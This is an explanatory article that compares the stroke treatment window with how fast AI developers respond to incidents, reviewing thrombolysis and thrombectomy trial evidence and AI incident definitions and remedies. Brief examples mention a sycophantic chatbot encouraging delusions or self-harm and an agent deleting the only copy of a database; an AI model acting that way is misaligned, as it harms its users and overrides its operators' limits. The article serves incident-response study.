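# The stroke treatment window as a model for how fast AI developers must respond to emerging harm

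## What is a treatment window, and what counts as responding to an AI incident?

A treatment window is the period after the onset of an illness in which doctors expect treatment to do more good than harm. The idea is best developed for ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The affected tissue dies over hours. Treatment can interrupt this process, and clinical trials have measured how much its benefit shrinks with delay. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar sequence of events. A system starts to behave harmfully or people start to misuse it, someone notices, and the company intervenes, early or late. Whether the two are similar enough for the comparison to be useful depends on what happens during each kind of event.

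### How an ischaemic stroke unfolds

An ischaemic stroke begins when something, usually a clot, blocks an artery that feeds the brain. Healthy brain tissue receives about 50 to 60 millilitres of blood per 100 grams each minute. *The Pathophysiology of Collateral Circulation in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Mangiardi, Bonura and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the flow drops to between 10 and 20 millilitres, cells stop working but keep their structure. Below that range they start to die within minutes.

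Blood flow drops more in some areas than in others. The core, where flow is lowest, is tissue that is already dead or certain to die. The penumbra, which surrounds the core, has stopped working but survives if blood returns in time. Tissue further out, in a zone of mild shortage that neurologists call oligaemia, recovers even without treatment. The core and the penumbra produce the same symptoms, so a patient who cannot move an arm may have less permanent damage than the examination suggests.

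When an artery closes, the pressure beyond the blockage falls and blood flows in from neighbouring vessels. This collateral circulation keeps the penumbra alive, but how well it works varies a good deal between people. One route is the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain, and an imaging survey cited by Mangiardi and colleagues found a complete ring in only 25% of cases. Even good collaterals only delay the growth of the core into the penumbra unless flow returns, and every additional 10 millilitres of core before treatment lowers the odds of a good recovery by 20 to 30%. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* (Gao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the border between core and penumbra also shifts with the depth and duration of the blood shortage, so elapsed time is a proxy for the state of the tissue.

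Treatment aims at reperfusion, the return of blood flow to the tissue beyond the blockage. Doctors restore it in two ways. Thrombolysis dissolves the clot with a drug, alteplase or tenecteplase. The drug binds to fibrin, the protein mesh that holds a clot together, and activates an enzyme that cuts the mesh apart. Thrombectomy removes the clot with a device that a specialist passes through the arteries. It matters most for large clots, which drugs often fail to clear. *Reperfusion therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (Bhaskar, Stanwell and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which thrombolysis reopened only 10% of blockages in the internal carotid artery, the main vessel to the front of the brain.

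Trials compare outcomes using the modified Rankin scale, a disability score from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). An independent observer usually assigns the score 90 days after the stroke. A patient who scores 0 to 2 can live without help from another person, according to the review *Automatic prediction of stroke treatment outcomes*.

The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the current American guideline, sets the standard window for thrombolysis at 4.5 hours from onset and allows later treatment for some patients whose scans still show tissue worth saving. The window closes because the penumbra shrinks, leaving less tissue to save, and because clots grow denser with age and resist the drug. The drug can also cause bleeding in the brain, and that risk is not justified when little tissue can be saved.

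Doctors do not always know when a stroke began. Some patients wake up with symptoms, and others are alone when the stroke happens and cannot describe it. Doctors then count the treatment window from "last known well", the last time anyone saw the patient without symptoms. An AI developer can similarly count from the last known good version, the most recent version known to have behaved acceptably.

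### What an AI incident is

The most widely used official definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set it out, an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of these harms:

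- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of cases, counts near misses as incidents. It had indexed more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses by the time of Hoffmann (2025), *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The broader usage suits a question about timing, because a near miss also has a beginning, a moment of recognition and an end. From here on, "AI incident" includes near misses.

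*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes separating attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data, from harm that arises through misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction include sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, when it encourages delusions or self-harm. In such a case the servers still run and the chatbot still responds, and users may like its answers.

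Some harms fit no definition of an incident. Hoffmann mentions the effects of heavy AI use on education and of AI companions on human relationships, which rarely show up as separate events. Without an event, there is no onset to count from, so a window measured in hours or days hardly applies to them.

### The stages of a response

Computer security has a standard cycle for handling incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps its steps of detection, containment and recovery onto NIST's version, which starts with preparation and ends with a review after the event. These stages help an organisation assign work. Dividing them further, into moments that one could in principle date, helps show how long each part of the response takes.

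| Stage | In an AI incident | In a stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The harmful process begins, noticed or not | The artery closes |
| First signal | A complaint, a news report or an odd pattern in the logs | The first symptom |
| Detection | Someone able to escalate the problem recognises it as one | A bystander or clinician suspects a stroke |
| Decision | The developer settles on an action | The stroke team reads the scan and chooses a treatment |
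| First mitigation | The first change meant to reduce the harm takes effect | The drug enters the vein, or the specialist punctures the artery |
| Containment | The system stops producing new harm | Blood reaches the tissue again |
| Remedy | The developer repairs the cause and helps those affected | Rehabilitation and prevention of another stroke; no treatment revives the core |

Hospitals routinely time parts of this sequence. The guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues tells hospitals that perform thrombectomy to track the time from arrival to arterial puncture, whether reperfusion succeeded, and how patients fare in the long term.

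The comparison is weakest at the start of the timeline. A patient who is awake usually feels a stroke as it happens, but an AI system can misbehave for days before anyone complains. The complaint may then be held up by a support team that has no power to escalate it. Slides by Japan's AI safety institute (AISI Japan) link this part of the delay to a system's observability, meaning how well its operators can see what it is doing. They link containment and recovery to controllability, meaning how precisely the operators can intervene.

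In both fields, first mitigation is also easy to confuse with containment. A specialist can open the artery and still fail to restore flow in the smallest vessels beyond it. In one pooled analysis that Gao and colleagues describe, about 30% of patients still had poorly supplied tissue after a technically successful thrombectomy. Similarly, a developer can announce a fix while the system keeps producing the same harm, only less often. Measuring response time only up to the announcement makes the response look faster than it was for users.

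### What a developer can do

A developer that runs its own system has a range of actions, here in rough order from quickest to slowest:

1. Change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This is an edit to a text.
2. Add a filter, a separate check that blocks certain requests or answers.
3. Restrict a feature, for instance by switching off image editing or withdrawing an AI agent's permission to delete files. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, without a person approving each step.)
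4. Roll back to an earlier version.
5. Suspend the whole system.
6. Retrain the model, test the result and release it.

The order is a rule of thumb. An engineer may need only minutes to shut a service down, but the decision to do so is likely to take longer because it takes the product away from every user. A rollback is quick if the old version is ready to run, but slow if other software now depends on the new one. The actions at the top of the list also tend to be the least reliable, since a model may not follow its instructions and users can find wording that a filter misses. A sensible response may use several actions in turn, such as changing the prompt to reduce the harm while engineers prepare a rollback. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds narrower measures, such as cutting off a customer's programmatic access to a model and freezing customers'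 ability to adapt it.

Not every company in the chain can do all of this. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot on its own model for an insurer, which makes OpenAI the developer and the insurer the deployer. The insurer can switch off its chatbot, but only OpenAI can retrain the underlying model.

No developer can recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer can take down the download page and release a better version, but neither step affects copies already downloaded. For openly released models, most of the list above therefore applies only to whatever service the developer itself still runs.

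Most evidence about how companies respond to AI incidents comes from the press. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article, and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add categories to an existing list of safety measures, including one for restrictions and rollbacks after the event and one for avoidance and denial. Denial can prolong people's exposure to the harm. The data miss much of what companies do, because engineering fixes and retraining usually stay in internal records while lawsuits and public statements reach the news. A published timeline may therefore omit a quiet repair that came first. The researchers also did not check whether companies carried out what they announced. The OECD's reporting framework gives no specific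 guidelines on corrective action, according to Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

### Three meanings of "compounding" harm

People often justify a fast response by saying that harm compounds. "Compounds" can mean any of three processes, each of which makes delay harmful in a different way.

Harm may simply accumulate at a steady rate. If a faulty system gives bad advice to 100 people an hour, each hour of delay harms another 100, whether it is the second hour or the fiftieth. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can still add up to a serious one.

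Harm may also lead to more harm, as when people who see an abusive image make more of them, or when a compromised agent gives an attacker access to other machines. Suppose there are 100 cases at first and the number doubles every hour, reaching 100 × 2<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* hours. Waiting from the second hour to the third then adds 400 cases, and waiting from the fifth to the sixth adds 3,200. Each hour of delay adds more cases than the one before, until the process runs out of people or machines to reach.

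Harm may also become irreversible, so that stopping the cause no longer undoes the damage. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database does irreversible harm in a moment. The OECD's definition of a serious incident also includes irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

A stroke is mainly the last of these processes, repeated across millions of cells. Each patch of penumbra crosses its own threshold at its own time, and the total damage is limited because the blocked artery supplies only so much tissue. The damage also feeds itself to some extent, because the brain swells after a large stroke and the swelling can injure more tissue.

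The question is whether AI incidents have a treatment window in the same sense. For them to have one, some harm must still be avoidable at onset, and the amount must shrink while the developer waits. The developer must also have an intervention that can prevent the remaining avoidable harm but does some harm of its own. At some point, intervening would do more harm than it prevents. If delay makes things worse but it never becomes too late to help, the developer still has reason to hurry but has no deadline like a stroke team's.

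## How much does each hour of delay cost a stroke patient?

Researchers have measured the harm from delay by estimating how much brain tissue dies each minute and by comparing how disabled patients are months later, depending on how soon treatment began. The tissue estimate is better known, but the disability comparison matters more for the treatment window because it shows how much patients gain from treatment.

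### Neurons lost per minute

Neurologists use the phrase "time is brain" to urge fast treatment. In *Time is brain* (2006), the neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated that a typical patient with a blocked large artery loses 1.9 million neurons each minute without treatment.

Saver calculated the rate of neuron loss from published estimates of three quantities. The human forebrain contains about 22 billion neurons, the dead tissue after a typical large-vessel stroke fills 54 millilitres, and the damage takes about 10 hours to reach that size. At the density these figures imply, roughly 21 million neurons per millilitre, the dead tissue once held about 1.14 billion neurons, or 5% of the forebrain's total. Dividing that number by 600 minutes gives a loss of 1.9 million neurons per minute. The same method gives a loss of 14 billion synapses and 12 kilometres of insulated nerve fibre per minute.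 Saver also compared the loss with normal ageing and found that an hour of untreated stroke ages the brain by 3.6 years.

The inputs are uncertain. Saver considered final volumes from 19 to 100 millilitres and durations from 6 to 18 hours. Changing one of these at a time gives results from about 0.7 million to 3.5 million neurons a minute, so the estimate is reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

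The figure is also an average, calculated by dividing the total loss by the stroke's duration, so it shows little about any particular minute. UCLA Health's *Timely treatment after stroke is crucial, UCLA researchers report* quotes Saver as saying that a stroke consumes 2 million additional neurons every minute until blood flow returns. That sounds like a constant rate, but the same total could come from a stroke that did most of its damage in the first hour.

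The larger problem is that the rate varies between patients. Desai, Rocha and colleagues (2019), in *High Variability in Neuronal Loss*, applied Saver's method to 415 people with a blockage in the internal carotid artery or the middle cerebral artery, one of its main branches. They calculated each patient's rate from the size of the core on a scan and the time since the patient was last known well. The mean was 2.03 million neurons a minute, close to Saver's estimate. The median was 0.9 million, so at least half the patients were losing neurons at less than half the rate Saver estimated, and a minority with very fast strokes raised the mean.

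Individual patients lost from under 35,000 to more than 27 million neurons a minute. At the fastest rate, a patient loses about 1.6 billion neurons in an hour, more than Saver's typical stroke destroys in ten hours. At the slowest rate, a patient loses about 2 million in an hour, or about what the average patient loses in a minute.

Some of the spread is measurement error. Suppose a woman goes to bed well at 11 p.m., has a stroke at 5 a.m. and reaches the scanner at 7 a.m. Counting from when she was last known to be well gives eight hours of damage instead of two, so her stroke appears to progress at a quarter of its true speed. But such errors are unlikely to explain a range of more than 700 to 1. Differences in collateral circulation probably account for much of the rest.

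Disability depends on where neurons die as well as how many. A small area of dead tissue in a region that controls speech or movement can do more harm than a larger one elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to follow patients to find out how much disability delay causes.

### What the thrombolysis trials found

In the early trials of clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, many patients bled into the brain, and doctors were cautious about the treatment. *Tissue plasminogen activator for acute ischemic stroke* (1995) changed this. It reported a trial in which the study group of the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS) randomly assigned 624 patients to alteplase or a placebo within three hours of onset. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving which.

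The trial had two parts. In the first, which had 291 patients, the investigators looked for early improvement after 24 hours, using the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), which scores symptom severity from 0 to 42. In the second, which had 333 patients, they looked at recovery after three months. According to Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018), they randomised patients who would start treatment within 90 minutes separately from those who would start between 91 and 180 minutes, so each period had its own placebo group.

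Primary Care Notebook's *NINDS rt-PA Stroke Study* reports that after three months, 31 to 50% of patients on alteplase had recovered completely or nearly so, compared with 20 to 38% on placebo. These are ranges because the investigators measured recovery on four scales. On each scale, the drug produced roughly 12 extra good recoveries for every 100 patients. The one-year follow-up, *Effects of tissue plasminogen activator for acute ischemic stroke*, gives the same three-month result in relative terms, which makes it sound larger: patients on alteplase were at least 30% more likely to have minimal or no disability.

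The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alteplase in 1996 for use within three hours of a stroke's onset. It was unclear whether the drug still worked after that. The second European Cooperative Acute Stroke Study (ECASS II), a trial of 800 patients with a six-hour limit, showed only a trend towards benefit. In ATLANTIS-A, a smaller American trial, 40% of the alteplase group had improved by at least four points on the NIH Stroke Scale after 24 hours, against 21% on placebo, but by day 30 the placebo group was ahead, 75% to 60%. Bhaskar and colleagues explain that the earlier trials had too few patients treated between 3 and 4.5 hours to show a benefit in that period.

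*Thrombolysis with alteplase 3 to 4.5 hours after acute ischemic stroke* (2008) reports the results of ECASS III, the third European trial, which focused on that period. The double-blind trial had industry funding and enrolled 821 patients at 130 sites in 19 countries, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. The odds of recovering with little or no disability were 1.34 times as high with alteplase as with placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.02 to 1.76. According to UMEM's *Educational Pearls*, a teaching site for emergency doctors, 14 patients had to be treated for one more to recover well. That is about 7 extra good outcomes per 100 patients treated.

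The difference between the 12 per 100 in NINDS and the 7 per 100 in ECASS III may not be due entirely to delay, because the two trials enrolled different patients. ECASS III excluded people over 80, people with an NIHSS score above 25, anyone taking anticoagulants and anyone with both diabetes and a previous stroke. Its patients had an average NIHSS score of 10, compared with 14 to 15 in NINDS. A fairer comparison requires the records of individual patients.

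*Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity* (Emberson, Lees and colleagues, 2014) assembled those records for 6,756 patients from nine trials, including NINDS and ECASS III. Almost half the patients came from the third International Stroke Trial (IST-3), in which more than half were over 80. The researchers defined a good outcome as a score of 0 or 1 on the modified Rankin scale after three to six months. A person with a score of 1 has some symptoms but can still do all their usual activities.

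| Delay from onset to treatment | Good outcome with alteplase | Good outcome without it | Extra good outcomes per 100 treated | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 hours | 259 of 787 (32.9%) | 176 of 762 (23.1%) | 10 | 1.75 (1.35–2.27) |
| Over 3 and up to 4.5 hours | 485 of 1,375 (35.3%) | 432 of 1,437 (30.1%) | 5 | 1.26 (1.05–1.51) |
| Over 4.5 hours | 401 of 1,229 (32.6%) | 357 of 1,166 (30.6%) | 2 | 1.15 (0.95–1.40) |

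The odds of a good outcome are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who do not. Within three hours, the odds were 259 to 528 with alteplase and 176 to 586 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.63, where 1 would mean the drug made no difference. The published figure of 1.75 is a little higher because Emberson and colleagues adjusted for age, stroke severity and differences between trials.

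In absolute terms, alteplase produces 10 extra good outcomes per 100 patients when given within three hours, 5 between 3 and 4.5 hours, and 2 after that. *Controversies in Thrombolysis* (Sandercock and Ricci, 2017) expresses the same results as numbers needed to treat of 10, 19 and 50. These figures already account for the bleeding that alteplase can cause, because a patient who dies or is disabled by a bleed does not count as a good outcome.

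The effect of a single hour's delay can only be estimated roughly, because each group includes patients treated after a range of delays. If the average patient in the 3-to-4.5-hour group began treatment one and a half to two hours later than the average patient in the early group, each hour of delay meant between two and three fewer good outcomes per 100 patients. So for most patients, an hour's delay does not change the result, and neither does the drug itself. Sandercock and Ricci estimate that 61% of patients with a moderate to severe stroke (an NIHSS score of 11 to 15) will die or depend on others even with thrombolysis.

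### What the thrombectomy trials found

*Time to Treatment With Endovascular Thrombectomy and Outcomes From Ischemic Stroke* (Saver, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) pooled the records of 1,287 patients from five randomised trials. Of these, 634 were assigned to thrombectomy plus medical treatment and 653 to medical treatment alone. Medical treatment included alteplase for most patients in both groups.

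Saver and colleagues used a common odds ratio, which counts an improvement anywhere on the modified Rankin scale. A patient who ends up able to walk with help instead of bedridden counts as a success by this measure, but not by the one Emberson and colleagues used. Saver and colleagues also reported how many patients could live independently, defined as a score of 0 to 2.

| Time from onset to arterial puncture | Common odds ratio for less disability (95% confidence interval) | Extra patients living independently per 100 treated |
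|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2.79 (1.96–3.98) | 24 |
| 6 hours | 1.98 (1.30–3.00) | 18 |
| 8 hours | 1.57 (0.86–2.88) | 14 |

By this estimate, each hour of delay means that about two fewer patients per 100 live independently afterward. The treatment's benefit starts higher than alteplase's and is still considerable after eight hours.

Saver and colleagues could demonstrate a benefit from thrombectomy up to 7 hours and 18 minutes after onset. At that point the lower end of the confidence interval reaches 1, so the data no longer rule out that thrombectomy makes no difference. This limit partly reflects the small number of late patients, since only 79 had entered the trials more than six hours after onset, which widened the confidence interval. The limit also depends on the outcome measure. Saver and colleagues had merged the two worst outcomes, severe disability and death, and when they separated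 them, the limit moved to 6 hours and 58 minutes. When they looked only at independence, the benefit was still barely statistically significant at eight hours.

They also looked separately at the 390 patients in whom thrombectomy had restored substantial blood flow. Of those whose blood flow was restored at three hours, 64% could live independently three months later, compared with 46% at eight hours, a loss of 3.6 percentage points per hour of delay. *Safety and Efficacy of Solitaire Stent Thrombectomy* (Campbell, Hill and colleagues, 2016), using data from four of the same five trials, found a smaller loss of one percentage point every 23 minutes, or 2.6 an hour.

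One result looks odd at first. Delay between onset and arrival at hospital had no visible effect on how much patients gained from thrombectomy. Delay after arrival had a large one, with each hour between the hospital door and arterial puncture lowering the proportion of thrombectomy patients who became independent by 14 percentage points. It would be a mistake to conclude that slow ambulances are harmless. Saver and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

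- Doctors decided who could enter the trials after patients had arrived. They turned away people whose strokes had already done extensive damage, and those were the people whom a slow journey had harmed most.
- Hospitals record arrival times accurately, but the time of onset is often a guess. Random errors in a measurement tend to hide its relationship with anything else.
- The core may grow faster some way into a stroke than at the start. Repeated brain scans have not clearly shown this, but the studies were small.

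The same uncertainty about onset would affect any attempt to time an AI developer's response.

### How researchers infer a window

These investigators randomised treatment among people who had arrived at different times, then examined how its effect changed with the delay. They did not randomise the delay itself, which would have meant telling some patients to wait while their brains were dying.

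Emberson and colleagues did this with a regression model. In simplified form, the model is:

log OR(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here OR(*t*) is the odds ratio for a good outcome when treatment starts *t* hours after onset. The constant *a* is the height of the line at *t* = 0, and *b* is how much the line rises or falls with each hour of delay. If *b* is zero, delay doesn't change how well the drug works. If *b* is negative, the benefit shrinks with delay and disappears at *t* = −*a*/*b*, where the odds ratio is 1.

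The researchers found a negative slope that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.016). They estimated that the benefit would reach zero at 6.3 hours (confidence interval 5.0 to 13.8). The upper limit is so high partly because only 198 patients received treatment after more than six hours. The estimate also assumes that the benefit declines in a straight line. If it fell steeply at first and then levelled off, it would reach zero at a different time, or not at all.

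The pooled alteplase trials show why a control group is needed. Among patients who received the drug, the proportion with a good outcome was nearly the same at every delay: 32.9%, 35.3% and 32.6%. Without the drug, only 23.1% of the early patients recovered well, compared with about 30% of the later ones, because patients with severe strokes had reached treatment sooner and had a worse outlook to begin with. The drug therefore helped early patients more, but the results for treated patients alone would hide this. A developer that compared its fast and slow responses to past AI incidents could likewise underestimate the harm of delay if its staff react fastest to the worst incidents.

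Randomisation solves this problem within each range of delays. Trials assigned alteplase at random among patients who arrived within three hours, so the treated and untreated groups should be alike in age, severity, collateral circulation and everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference in their outcomes is therefore the effect of the drug.

Randomisation does not make the early patients comparable with the late ones. If alteplase works better in the early group, the reason could be the shorter delay or some other difference between the groups. For example, if patients with severe strokes responded better to the drug and also reached hospital sooner, early treatment would look more effective even if time did not matter. *Details of a prospective protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis* (2013), the plan for the alteplase analysis, addresses part of this problem by allowing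 the drug's effect to vary with delay, age and severity at once, because the three tend to go together. The researchers chose these factors before seeing the results of IST-3, because testing more factors makes a false pattern more likely. After this adjustment, delay still changed the drug's effect, and there was no clear evidence that age or severity did.

The adjustment did not include collateral circulation or the size of the core. The mix of trials also differed between the delay groups, since NINDS supplied 40% of the patients in the early group and almost none in the others. IST-3 doctors enrolled patients when they were uncertain whether alteplase would help, so people who clearly qualified for treatment may have received it outside the trial. Emberson and colleagues reply that a hidden difference would substantially distort their results only if it changed how well the drug works,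 and not just how well patients recover. That is a reasonable defence against most hidden differences, but it is weaker against collateral circulation, which affects how much tissue is left to save.

Such differences are visible in the thrombectomy trials. Of the patients who entered within two hours, 75% had scans with little or no sign of damage, compared with 41% of those who entered between four and six hours. Four of the five trials also formally excluded people with a large core. If two people reach hospital six hours after onset, doctors may enrol the one with good collaterals and a small core but exclude the one with poor collaterals, whose core is already large. The late group then consists mostly of people with slow strokes, who still benefit from treatment, and the data leave out patients for whom the six hours were decisive.

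This kind of selection makes delay look less harmful than it is. Both Campbell and colleagues and Saver and colleagues think it weakened the relationship they found between time and outcome. The curves cover only patients who still qualified for treatment when they arrived. An hour of delay probably does more harm, on average, to a person whose stroke has just begun, because they might stop qualifying while they wait.

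Data from routine care do not establish how much harm each hour of delay causes, because they usually lack an untreated group. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* found that patients who had the procedure within 4.5 hours recovered best and that those who had it after six hours died more often. The link weakened once the analysis accounted for the severity of the stroke and the site of the blockage. Differences between patients therefore explain some of the apparent harm from delay in hospital records.

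There is strong evidence that delay reduces the benefit of treatment. This happens with both a drug and a mechanical device, and it fits what happens to the penumbra. The amount of benefit lost per hour is less certain, and the time when treatment stops helping is even less certain.

### Why the cut-off is sharper than the decline

The standard window for alteplase closes 4.5 hours after stroke onset, but nothing in the brain changes abruptly at that point. A patient treated at 4 hours and 25 minutes can expect almost the same benefit as one treated ten minutes later, just outside the window.

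The time limits come largely from the design of the trials. The limit was three hours in NINDS and 4.5 hours in ECASS III. Emberson and colleagues divided their patients at the same points because drug licences and earlier trials had used them. For patients treated after 4.5 hours, they found an odds ratio of 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.40. That interval is compatible with slight harm, but also with a larger benefit than they estimated for patients treated between 3 and 4.5 hours. The result therefore doesn't establish whether late treatment works on average.

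Regulators and guideline writers have set different time limits based on similar evidence. When Emberson and colleagues published their analysis, alteplase was licensed for use up to 4.5 hours in Europe and 3 hours in the United States. *Update in the Early Management and Reperfusion Strategies* describes how American guidelines nevertheless recommended the drug up to 4.5 hours for eligible patients. In 2016, guidelines in the United States, Europe and Canada recommended thrombectomy within 6 hours. The FDA had cleared the devices for use up to 8 hours, and the Canadian guidelines allowed treatment up to 12 hours for selected patients.

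A fixed limit is still useful because an emergency team can apply it quickly, and it protects patients from a risky drug when the average benefit has become doubtful. But it can make any time inside the window seem equally good. A patient who arrives one hour after onset and then waits two hours for alteplase is still treated within the limit. At the rate estimated from the pooled trials, the wait lowers the patient's chance of a good recovery by around five percentage points.

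The limit can also be too short for some patients, because it reflects an average. Endovascular Today's *What is the relevance of time in acute stroke treatment* describes patients whose brains tolerate poor blood flow for much longer. Doctors can now identify these patients with scans and treat them long after the usual window has closed.

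## Why can some stroke patients be treated many hours later?

Until 2018, doctors mostly used the time since a patient was last known well to decide who could have treatment. Someone who went to bed at 11 p.m. and woke with symptoms at 7 a.m. had missed the window for both thrombolysis and thrombectomy, even if the artery had closed at 6:30 a.m. Doctors now treat many such patients, because scans let them estimate how much of the affected tissue is still alive.

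### What the scans show

An ordinary computed tomography (CT) scan can show bleeding in the brain, which rules out thrombolysis, but not the penumbra. A perfusion scan estimates the penumbra's size from blood flow. Staff inject a tracer into a vein, and the scanner takes a series of images as the tracer passes through the brain. Software then calculates how much blood each area receives and how late the tracer arrives.

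*Thrombectomy for Stroke at 6 to 16 Hours* (Albers, Marks and colleagues, 2018) describes a 59-year-old man who woke with a severe stroke 13 hours after he was last known well. By time alone, he was seven hours too late for thrombectomy. Blood flow was below 30% of normal in 23 millilitres of his brain, which the software counted as core. The tracer arrived more than six seconds late in a region of 128 millilitres. Subtracting the core leaves about 105 millilitres of penumbra, so treatment might still have saved four-fifths of the affected tissue.

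Another method compares two types of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI) detects changes in how water moves through injured tissue and can show a stroke within minutes. Fluid-attenuated inversion recovery (FLAIR) shows water building up in the tissue, which usually takes hours to become visible. If the damage appears on DWI but not on FLAIR, the stroke probably began within the past 4.5 hours.

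The MRI comparison gives doctors an approximate onset time, so they can apply the usual time limit. A perfusion scan makes the onset time less important because it estimates how much tissue can still be saved, however old the stroke is.

### Thrombectomy up to 24 hours

Nogueira and Jovin (2018) led DAWN, a trial of thrombectomy in 206 patients last known well 6 to 24 hours earlier. All had a blockage in the internal carotid artery or the middle cerebral artery. The investigators measured the core with a scan but inferred the penumbra from the patient's symptoms. As *Ischemic stroke with unknown onset of symptoms* explains, severe symptoms with a small core suggest that much of the affected tissue is still alive. Patients could enter the trial if they met one of these rules:

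- aged 80 or over, with a score of at least 10 on the NIH Stroke Scale and a core under 21 millilitres;
- under 80, with a score of at least 10 and a core under 31 millilitres;
- under 80, with a score of at least 20 and a core of 31 to 50 millilitres.

Albers and colleagues' DEFUSE 3 trial enrolled 182 patients at 38 American hospitals between 6 and 16 hours after they were last known well. To qualify, patients needed a perfusion scan showing a core under 70 millilitres, a penumbra of at least 15 millilitres, and a total poorly supplied region at least 1.8 times the size of the core. About 40% of the patients would not have qualified for DAWN, many because their symptoms were too mild.

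| | DAWN | DEFUSE 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Living independently at 90 days, with thrombectomy | 49% | 45% |
| Living independently at 90 days, without it | 13% | 17% |
| Dead at 90 days, with and without thrombectomy | 19% and 18% | 14% and 26% |
| Bleeding in the brain that caused symptoms, with and without thrombectomy | 6% and 3% | 7% and 4% |

For every 100 patients treated, thrombectomy left 36 more living independently in DAWN and 28 more in DEFUSE 3. Both trials stopped early because interim results were so favourable, and early stopping tends to exaggerate an effect. Stryker funded DAWN and makes the device used in it. Its staff analysed the data, overseen by independent statisticians. DEFUSE 3 had public funding and reached a similar result. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite AURORA, which pooled individual patient data from several trials and found a common odds ratio of 2.54 for less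 disability when thrombectomy took place between 6 and 24 hours.

Some of these "late" patients may have had strokes recent enough for ordinary treatment. More than half the patients in DAWN woke up with their symptoms, and only about one in eight had a witnessed stroke. The median patient entered the trial 12 to 13 hours after being last known well, but only about five hours after anyone noticed symptoms. DEFUSE 3 provides better evidence on whether late treatment works, because 66 of its patients had a witnessed onset and entered the trial a median of 9.5 hours after it. Thrombectomy appeared to help them too, although the group was small.

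### Thrombolysis when the onset is late or unknown

WAKE-UP tested alteplase in people who did not know when their stroke had begun. Patients had to start treatment within 4.5 hours of noticing symptoms and have damage that was visible on DWI but not clearly visible on FLAIR. The investigators excluded people who were due to have thrombectomy or whose damage covered more than a third of the middle cerebral artery's territory. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that 53.3% of the alteplase group recovered with little or no disability, compared with 41.8% on placebo. That is about 11 extra good outcomes per 100 patients, close to the 10 per 100 that the pooled trials found for treatment within three hours of a known onset. One would expect a similar benefit if the scans had picked out recent strokes. THAWS, a smaller trial that selected patients in the same way, found no benefit, but it used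 a lower dose and stopped after 131 patients when the WAKE-UP results came out.

EXTEND used perfusion scans to select 225 patients, who were given either alteplase or placebo. Their symptoms had started between 4.5 and 9 hours earlier, or they had woken with symptoms and were within 9 hours of the midpoint of their sleep. To qualify, patients needed a core under 70 millilitres, a penumbra over 10 millilitres, and a poorly supplied region more than 1.2 times the size of the core. After 90 days, 35.4% of patients given alteplase had little or no disability, compared with 29.5% of those given placebo.

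The ratio of those two percentages is 1.2. After adjustment it was 1.44 (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.06), so the evidence for a benefit was borderline and depended on the adjustment. Alteplase also caused more brain bleeds with symptoms, which occurred in 6.2% of treated patients and 0.9% of those on placebo. When researchers combined EXTEND with two similar trials, 414 patients in total, they found a clearer benefit (odds ratio 1.86, confidence interval 1.15 to 2.99) and again more bleeding.

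About three-quarters of the patients in EXTEND had large-vessel blockages, for which they would now receive thrombectomy. Two later trials suggest that late thrombolysis is most useful where a hospital cannot remove the clot. In TRACE-III, 516 Chinese patients with large-vessel blockages received tenecteplase or standard care 4.5 to 24 hours after onset. Almost none had thrombectomy, and the drug raised the proportion with little or no disability from 24.2% to 33.0%. Patients in TIMELESS were selected in much the same way but had rapid access to thrombectomy, and tenecteplase made no clear difference.

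### Patients with large cores

DAWN and DEFUSE 3 excluded people with a large core, on the assumption that they had too little brain tissue left to save. Six trials have since tested that assumption. Most of them selected patients with the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS), which divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery into ten regions and subtracts a point for each one that looks damaged. A score of 10 means no visible damage, and a score of 5 or less means a large core.

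Five of the six trials found that thrombectomy helped. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that 19.5% of patients with large cores could live independently after thrombectomy, compared with 7.5% after medical treatment alone, so doctors had to treat about eight people for one more to become independent. Because four in five patients still could not live independently after thrombectomy, the guideline advises doctors to discuss with patients and families what outcome they would accept.

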